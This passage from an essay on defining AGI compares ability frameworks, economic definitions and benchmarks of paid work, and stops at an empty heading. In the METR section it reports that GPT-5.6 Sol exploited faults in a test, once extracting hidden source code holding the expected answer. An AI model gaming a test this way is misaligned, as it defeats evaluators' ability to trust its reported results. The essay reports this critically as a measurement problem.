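A score of 100% requires mastery of everything on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is more than having a college degree. The total is therefore not a percentage of an ordinary graduate's ability. Many graduates would lose points for calculus, musical judgement or mental rotation. Google DeepMind's Burnell and colleagues cite the framework among efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without scores from real adults, nobody can tell whether a typical graduate would get 95% or 75%, or how large the gap is between GPT-5 and a person.

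The scores also involve judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they don't supply a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Anyone can test a model by hand with the best questions available, so two graders may reach different totals. The advantage is that companies can't train their models on a fixed test. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest rewording questions to catch models that have practised on very similar ones.

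### Jagged profiles and workarounds

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, meaning its abilities are far above human level in some areas and below it in others. It scores best in areas with an enormous amount of written material to learn from, and worst at storing new memories, which most people do all day without trying.

Developers can hide some of these weaknesses. A model that cannot remember a company's software from one day to the next can reread all of it every morning, if it fits in the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up with a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context, and that a search engine can't replace a memory of one's own experiences.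 They think people who mistake such workarounds for broad ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

In the hospital example, this framework would probably treat the model's notes on its patients as a contortion, while Burnell and colleagues would count them as part of the system. Testing the model with its notes better predicts how it would perform on the ward. If it fails when the notes run to thousands of pages, testing it without them better explains why.

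### Averages and weakest links

GPT-5's 57% is an average, so its perfect score in mathematics offsets its zero in memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. They describe the total as a convenience and recommend publishing the scores for every ability.

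One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 scored 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, so its geometric mean is zero. One point instead of zero for memory storage would have raised its average from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean from 0% to about 49%. Such a large jump from one point makes the geometric mean a poor way to track progress.

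Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise. The average and the geometric mean both belong to a family called generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Take a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another:

- With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50.
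- As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, 30.
- With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, 18.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lower score, 10.

Fourati calculates M(p) for every p between −1 and 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. A system with equal scores on all ten abilities would score the same as on the ordinary average. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would have an ordinary average of 90% but score a little under 40% on Fourati's measure.

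The formula is undefined for scores of zero when p is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's resulting geometric mean of 16% is an artefact of the number chosen, since using one in a thousand instead of one in a million would have made it about 31%. The combined score is much less sensitive to this choice, and GPT-5 would still get about 22% if the zeros were kept.

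The main argument for this measure is that abilities depend on each other. Fourati cites evidence that limits on people's working memory and processing speed also limit their reasoning, so a serious weakness in one ability should reduce the value of the others. Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to the model's average. I wouldn't give this comparison much weight, because there is no reason for a percentage of puzzles solved to match a combination of ten ability scores.

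*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a stricter approach. It sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and scores a system by its worst result in each family. A system reaches a level only if all of these scores pass the threshold for that level, so excellent reasoning could not make up for poor memory.

Under weakest-link scoring, a deaf historian's zero for auditory processing would make the geometric mean zero, even though the average could still be 90%. Nobody would conclude from this that the historian lacks general intelligence. The result also depends on how finely the testers divide the abilities, and with enough subdivisions most people would score zero on at least one. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean to the narrower tests within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19% and its hearing score fell from 60% to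 almost zero, partly because it had scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement.

The right rule for combining scores depends on how real tasks combine abilities. Managing a long project takes both planning and memory, so an average overrates a system that plans brilliantly but forgets what the client asked for. A weakest-link score underrates a system with poor hearing on tasks such as translating a letter, which takes no hearing. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how much each ability matters for practical tasks. Until they do, any value of p is partly a guess.

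### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not combining the scores. They divide cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

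The list overlaps a good deal with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the differences affect a system's score. Mathematics isn't a separate faculty, so it doesn't account for a tenth of the score, as it does in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 framework. Learning is separate from memory because a system might fail to learn a new fact, or learn it but not retain it. Speed isn't on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately for every task. The 2025 framework gives speed ten points, so a faster chip could bring the same model closer to AGI.

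Their procedure has three steps:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and developers should not have seen them. An independent party checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the adults the system outperforms. The ten percentages are its cognitive profile.

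A system that beat 620 of 1,000 adults on the memory tests would be at the 62nd percentile for memory. Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile. A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some everyday tasks. One above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, they write, and would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty, though they would want further tests before drawing conclusions. They don't say which profile would count as AGI.

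The share of people who are above the median in all ten faculties must be well below half. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be about one in a thousand (0.5^10), but they are related, so the true share is higher. A system above the median in all ten would be more consistent than most of the people it was compared with.

Of the three frameworks, this one makes the most careful comparison with people, but in March 2026 it was still a plan for a measurement. The paper has no results for real systems, only three profiles of hypothetical ones. Burnell and colleagues say that tests for much of their list of abilities don't exist yet. The largest gaps are in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other abilities are public, so models may have trained on them.

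### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Tests designed for people can mislead when given to a machine. In one working-memory task, the test-taker repeats a short list of numbers in reverse. A person has to hold the numbers in mind, but a language model can look back at them in its prompt. Burnell and colleagues discuss a similar problem with reading. People take in text through their eyes or fingers, while a model receives it directly as tokens, which makes some tasks easier and others, such as spelling, unexpectedly hard. They would require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

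A more general problem concerns why intelligence tests work on people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, g, which gives each person a single number. Differences in g typically account for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real capacity or a by-product of tests that draw on overlapping skills. In either case, a person's scores on a few tests give some indication of how they would do on many others.

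In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a general factor in AI by treating 39 language models as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores.

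Some of this is an effect of time, because later AI models do better than earlier ones on nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the figure fell to 77%. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found 66% across 591 models. Both figures are still above the usual human range, but models' scores also rise and fall together because the models learn from much of the same text and their developers aim at the same well-known benchmarks.

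A strong general factor is also compatible with a very jagged profile. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 100 in mathematics and 0, 10 and 20 in memory. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, yet every model is far better at mathematics than at memory. The factor describes how models differ from each other, while jaggedness describes how one model's abilities differ from human ones. Krakauer's five main benchmarks include no test of hearing, vision or remembering something from yesterday, so they did not cover most of the areas where GPT-5 was weak.

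Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among models from mid-2024, and 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer treats it as suggestive. That figure might also reflect a ceiling effect, since correlations become unreliable when nearly every model gets close to full marks. Across models from all periods, the factor still accounted for 93% of the variation.

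Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most of the benchmarks are negatively correlated once the general factor is removed. Much of this negative correlation is a mathematical result of removing the factor. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. The five remainders for each model must then add up to about zero. If they also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation will be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The way the benchmarks grouped is more informative, because advanced science grouped with competition mathematics, and programming with school arithmetic. This suggests that difficult reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills in these models.

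Ilić and Gignac concluded that benchmark scores show achievement, not intelligence. They found that the scores fit crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill), with little sign of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new kinds of problem). This resembles Chollet's distinction between having skills and acquiring them. However, Ilić and Gignac's study predates the recent ARC results, which are much better evidence of fluid ability than anything available in 2024.

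Defenders of human-based tests reasonably reply that humans are the only example of general intelligence anyone has. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a system's strengths can mask its weaknesses on broad tasks, so testing each ability separately reveals more. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities missing from their list, such as the laser-based perception some already have. They present the list as a starting point for research and intend to revise it.

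This defence works better for low scores than for high ones. A model that cannot recall what a user told it yesterday has a real limitation, whether or not the test correlates with anything else. In a person, a high score in mathematics is a fairly good sign that they can also hold a plan in working memory and learn a new job. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, so a machine needs a separate test for each of those abilities.

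## What "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" means

The economic definition of AGI compares machines with people at actual work, which ability scores don't measure directly. OpenAI adopted this definition in its 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nearly every phrase in that definition has more than one reasonable reading, so whether a machine qualifies as AGI can depend on the reading chosen.

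### The employment test

The idea is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test" that would require AI programs to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of jobs, which includes programmers, paralegals, financial examiners, dishwashers, roofers' helpers, home health aides and marriage counsellors. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things". *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, ranks the employment test as more demanding than one that requires a robot to attend university and earn a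 degree.

Nilsson's test requires machines only to do a job "acceptably", while OpenAI's definition requires them to outperform people. Nilsson also measures progress by the fraction of jobs machines can do, whereas OpenAI sets a threshold without specifying the unit of work. Machines that could do 60% of all jobs about as well as a mediocre employee, and none of them better, would score 60% on Nilsson's test but make no progress toward meeting OpenAI's definition.

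OpenAI's definition has a practical function because the company's charter commits it to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Estimating that chance requires knowing what counts as success. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly added a financial condition of about $100 billion in returns for early investors, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

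### How autonomous, and how many systems

The words "highly autonomous" exclude ordinary tools. A combine harvester outperforms people with scythes, but it needs a driver. Human employees aren't fully autonomous either, since they take instructions, ask questions and have managers who check their work. A sensible reading is that the machine should need no more direction than a competent employee in the same job. This is only an interpretation, though, and Aguilera Briones lists supervision among the things the charter's wording leaves open.

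Supervision can cancel out most of a machine's advantage. Suppose a lawyer takes 60 minutes to draft a contract, while a machine takes one minute but a lawyer then spends 45 minutes checking the draft. Although the machine drafts sixty times faster, the whole job takes only about a quarter less time. If the firm trusted the machine enough to check only one contract in twenty, the average checking time would fall to a little over two minutes per contract, and the machine could fairly be said to be doing the work.

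The plural "systems" also matters. On another page, quoted by the blogger jkendall327, OpenAI describes AGI as "a highly autonomous system". If many systems can meet the definition jointly, a thousand specialised programs could do so by each handling one occupation, even though each would be narrow AI. If a single system has to meet it, that system must be able to do the accounts, teach a class and plan a building. The two cases might affect employment similarly, but only the second requires general ability.

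### What it takes to outperform a worker

A machine can beat a person on speed and cost while losing on quality or reliability. Suppose a translation program takes seconds and costs pennies, but makes a serious mistake every hundred pages, while a good translator makes one every thousand. The program outperforms the translator on restaurant menus, but probably not on instructions for a heart drug. One way to combine these measures is to ask which a well-informed customer would choose at the going prices.

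OpenAI's wording neither requires nor rules out a cost condition. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) explicitly requires that AI be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Under that definition, robots that could do most human labour would not count if they were too expensive to replace low-wage workers. The drawback is that a machine could become AGI because electricity got cheaper, without gaining any new ability.

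The definition also doesn't specify which humans the machine has to outperform. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that people differ so much at any kind of cognitive work that there is no single human level. *Pathways to AGI* notes that some discussions compare the machine with many people together, or even with all of humanity. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind matched OpenAI's definition to their 99th-percentile level, but a machine that beat the median worker in most occupations would also fit the wording.

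The comparison also depends on whether the human workers may use AI themselves. A worker with access to the same system can always submit its answer unchanged, so the system alone can beat that worker on quality only when the worker makes a good answer worse, although it can still win on speed and cost. If workers may not use AI, the system can outperform them on quality too, but the comparison is then with a kind of worker who is disappearing from many offices.

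### Most of what?

Jobs are bundles of tasks. A machine that outperformed people at four-fifths of the tasks in every job would win at 80% of tasks and 0% of jobs. Counting by hours or by wages avoids that problem and raises another. Take an economy with three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40% | 55% |
| Care | 30% | 20% |
| Manual trades | 30% | 25% |

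Suppose a machine outperforms people at all office work and at nothing else, and that office work accounts for 55% of wages but only 40% of hours worked. If "most" means more than half, the machine meets the definition when work is measured by wages, but not when it is measured by hours. Hours measure how much of people's working time the machine could take over, while wages measure how much employers pay for that work. The phrase "economically valuable" slightly favours wages.

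Real economies have the same kind of gap. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) found that people could do 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, entirely from home. This is a rough guide to the work open to a machine that can use a computer but has no body. Such a machine could outperform people at all of these jobs and still fall short of half by either count. Its share would be higher if we counted tasks instead of jobs, because nurses and electricians do paperwork too, and lower if we counted work worldwide, because Dingel and Neiman found that poorer countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

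### Work without a price

"Economically valuable" work most naturally means work that somebody pays for. An hour of childcare then counts if a nursery employee provides it, but not if the child's father does. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) regard this focus on paid work as a choice about values, because it treats other kinds of work as worth less. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made a similar criticism in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*.

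Counting unpaid work can change whether a machine meets the definition. Suppose people in the example economy do as many hours of unpaid care as of paid care. Valuing those hours at a paid carer's wage raises the total from 100 to 120. Office work's share falls to 55/120, or about 46%, so the machine that passed when only wages were counted now fails.

Physical work has economic value, since people pay for it. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. But that was three years after the charter, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2018. If we left out only the manual trades, office work would rise to 57% of hours and 73% of wages, and the machine would pass by both measures.

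Some abilities are rarely sold on their own. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which may have economic value indirectly, through a novel or a good chief executive. Aguilera Briones makes the broader objection that economic value isn't a property of a mind. A machine can displace a worker simply because it is cheap. It can also match people at something very few employers pay for, such as composing string quartets, and come barely any closer to meeting the definition.

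### When the work gets cheaper

Even if everyone agreed to count by wages, the machine's success could change the result. Set the total value of work in the example at 100, of which office work is 55. Firms start running copies of the machine and compete for customers until the price of office work has fallen by 90%. If customers buy the same amount as before, office work is now worth 5.5, and its share of the total is

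5.5 ÷ (5.5 + 20 + 25) ≈ 11%

The machine does the same tasks as well as before, but at the new prices it no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains why prices would move this way. Competition pushes the price of work that machines can do towards the cost of computing, while pay rises for work that resists automation. If pay for care and manual trades rose by half, office work would shrink further, to about 7.5% of the total. The paper argues that a job's exposure to automation depends more on how easily someone can measure the result than on how much skill the job takes. The higher pay for work that resists automation could therefore fall if someone found a new way to measure the results.

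The 11% figure assumes competition and unchanged demand. A single company that owned the machine and charged 10% less than human workers would keep office work at about 52% of the total, so the machine would still pass. It would be odd if a machine's general intelligence depended on whether its owner had a monopoly. Customers might also buy much more office work once it was cheap, but they would have to buy more than eight times as much to bring its share back above half of the total.

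If "work" means whatever employers currently pay people to do, a task tends to drop off the list once machines have taken it over. More than half of England's workers once worked in agriculture, and machines now do most of what they did. Food became cheap and people moved into other jobs, many of them new, so we wouldn't say that tractors do most of today's economically valuable work. Machines could take over one occupation after another for a century without ever meeting the "most" threshold. New tasks are also why Goldfeder and colleagues call OpenAI's definition "not assessable".

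### Fixing the list of work

The obvious fix is to choose a base year and keep using its list of work and prices. In the example, office work would then keep its original 55% share however its price changed. Aguilera Briones describes a threshold of this kind, common in forecasting and risk research: AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

A fixed list goes out of date, though. Tractors, power looms and other simple machines might eventually have covered most of a list of valuable work drawn up in 1800, and none of them has any general ability. With enough time, narrow automation can cover any fixed list. The list also omits jobs invented after the base year, which would be the best test of whether a machine can adapt to new work. Updating the list every few years would add those jobs, but it would also bring in new prices.

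Adding a deadline to the definition would remove much of the difficulty. A machine that could do 90% of 2025's jobs by 2030 would have to be either very capable or the product of an extraordinary burst of specialised engineering. The same achievement in 2125 would be much weaker evidence that the machine was very capable.

Economists sometimes treat the list of tasks as fixed for convenience. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models human work as a set of unchanging basic tasks that differ in complexity. In the model, wages first rise and then fall as machines take over more of these tasks. Beyond a certain level of automation, labour is no longer scarce, even though people still have to do some of the tasks. That level depends partly on how much capital the economy has, so there is no reason to expect it at the halfway mark that "most" suggests.

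### Being able to do a job and getting it

Employment can be a misleading test of whether machines outperform people, because people may keep doing work that machines could do better. The theory of comparative advantage explains why. Suppose a person can write two reports or make one repair in an hour, while a machine can write 100 reports or make ten repairs. The machine is better at both. But in the time each takes to make one repair, the machine could write ten reports and the person only two. If the person takes over one repair from the machine, together they produce eight more reports with the same number of repairs. Foresight Institute concludes that people could still usefully trade with machines that were better at everything, as long as the machines' relative strengths differed from ours.

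A job of this kind might pay very little. If anyone can rent the machine for $5 an hour, a repair costs 50 cents, and a person who makes one repair an hour can't earn more than 50 cents an hour. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, complains that economists ignore this scenario, in which machines do almost every job for less than people need to live on. So people could still have work after machines outperformed them at all of it, but the work might not pay enough to live on.

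Law and custom can also keep a capable machine from being used. Morris and colleagues see this as a weakness of the economic definition, since a machine creates economic value only when it is in use. Their own levels of AGI don't depend on deployment. Replacing workers also doesn't show that a machine outperforms them. A company might replace its telephone staff with a program that costs a tenth as much, even though the quality is lower and customers like it less.

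Defining AGI by what machines could do makes it harder to check whether a machine qualifies because, as Aguilera Briones points out, feasibility is difficult to establish without deployment. A test can show that a machine writes a good legal memo, but much of a lawyer's job is work like noticing over several months that a client has left something out. Researchers have begun to measure AI on real paid tasks, which helps, but each task is only a small part of a job.

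### Why anyone would keep this definition

Despite its ambiguities, the economic definition concerns something that matters to nearly everyone. If machines could do most paid work better than people, wages, taxes and workers' bargaining power would probably all change, regardless of how psychologists rated the machines' memory. The definition also doesn't require a theory of mind, since people can check whether a machine's tax returns are correct without deciding whether it understands tax law. Morris and colleagues consider this focus on results a strength and add that economic value could serve as a measure.

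Another advantage is that human jobs are so varied that it would be hard to find one trick that worked for bookkeepers, nurses and roofers. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a simpler economic test, in which an AI gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. The result would be easy to score, but a machine could pass just by being very good at trading. Morris and colleagues also worry about giving an AI no target except profit.

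Aguilera Briones thinks the definition may suit forecasting AI's effect on labour, but not measuring cognition directly. That seems right, but even a labour forecast would need a fixed list of work, a stated group of workers and a rule about cost.

OpenAI still has the charter on its website, but it has made little use of the definition in 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone and wrote of "truly general AI", but he defined neither term and mentioned no test based on work. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that the new principles play AGI down and give more attention to AI's present effects on society. In June, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist published a plan that included a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth and rejected the goal of automating everything, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating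 everything is not the future we want*.

Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives the company's definition as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". That definition does not mention work, and a machine without a body could meet it while being unable to do most of a home health aide's job.

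## How AI now compares with people at paid work

Nobody has tested AI on most economically valuable work, so researchers test it on samples. In the second half of 2026, the best models could finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a week, while the top score on a test of real freelance projects was below 16%. Much of the difference comes from how the testers chose the work and what they accepted as a good result.

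### Office tasks with a clear brief

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models do economically valuable tasks. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals in each occupation wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and did the tasks themselves. Other professionals then compared a model's version with the human one, without knowing which was which.

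A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at launch, with just under 50%. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Those scores are about a year old, and later models are much stronger.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar tests. They expected progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but noted that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that a model could do a whole job.

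A win rate also counts every loss equally. If an expert prefers the model's memo in 70 cases out of 100, the model's memos in the other 30 might be slightly clumsier than the human ones, or they might cite laws that don't exist, and the difference would matter a great deal to an employer.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, another broad test of professional work, for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the American government's database of occupations. Kan and colleagues think AI's value will be concentrated in a few fields, so their own test has 206 tasks from eleven fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for a company deciding which model to buy, but it is less useful for a definition of AGI based on "most"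 work, which also has to cover the fields where AI is a poor investment.

OpenAI lists Agents' Last Exam among the tests on which GPT-6 Astra achieved state-of-the-art results in September 2026. This result compares Astra with other models, and even the best model can perform well below a competent employee.

OSWorld 2.0 tests a more basic skill, operating a computer through its screen as an office worker does. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. People completed roughly 72% of the tasks in the original 2024 OSWorld, but this doesn't establish how they would do on the new version. Astra fails more than a quarter of the tasks, so anyone using it for this kind of work would have to check the results.

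### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index using jobs that clients had already paid people to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

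An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators then compare it with what the professional delivered and judge whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When the test came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of the 240 projects, or 15.8%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. A poor set-up is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

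One project was to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's version was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another project included a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model it should have been based on was bare and misshapen.

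An evaluator has to open the project in the right software to notice that kind of fault. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the score from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Its weakness was that, like the agents, it had trouble operating professional software.

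The results also show that a low success rate can make cheap work expensive. The testers capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project, a quarter of the average price of the human work. But if every project used the full amount and only 15.8% were acceptable, each acceptable project would cost about $950, not counting the time spent finding them. A firm could lower that cost by giving the model only the kinds of project it does well.

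GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, partly because the index's freelance projects include much more video, audio and three-dimensional design. The standard is also different. A GDPval grader says which of two documents is better, while a client who ordered an animated advertisement needs usable pictures, timing and sound, so one bad component can make an otherwise excellent project unacceptable.

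### How a time horizon works

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of task they can complete, an approach it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

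To find the horizon, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. The AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

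P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, about five and a half times shorter. Those two points imply b is about 0.81. The last two rows below extend the same curve to higher success rates.

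| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. The 30-second figure is therefore only inferred from the curve. Still, it shows why a model with a two-hour horizon can't be left to do two-hour jobs unsupervised.

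On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task therefore doesn't always help. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could hand those over with some confidence.

### A week of work, roughly

GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to The Information's account of METR's latest results, which Faisal (2026) cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The length of tasks that AI models can finish was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

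If the week refers to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and Astra's success rate falls as steeply with task length as GPT-5's, Astra's 80% horizon would be about seven hours. If its success rate fell more steeply, the two horizons would be closer together.

Progress has been faster than Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't take the exact figure literally.

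Long horizons are hard to measure because long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. By January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The results had also become more sensitive to the method. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Cheating can matter far more than that. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The first figure seems the most relevant to employers, who would not accept a trick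 that fooled the test in place of a working program. But it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

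Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

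### Clean tasks and messy ones

A model with a week-long horizon on METR's tasks may still be unable to replace an employee for a week, because the tasks have clear goals, need no background knowledge of a particular company, and mostly produce results that a program can check. A task that METR rates at two hours would take a new hire or an outside contractor about that long, but someone who knows the project may need much less time. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking it.

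Outside software, the time a task takes a person may not be a good guide to how hard it is for AI. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for the Remote Labor Index and found that models' success did not fall as projects got longer, so a time horizon would have been meaningless. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

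METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that models are trained with reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to apply when nobody will know for a year whether a research idea was any good.

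### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

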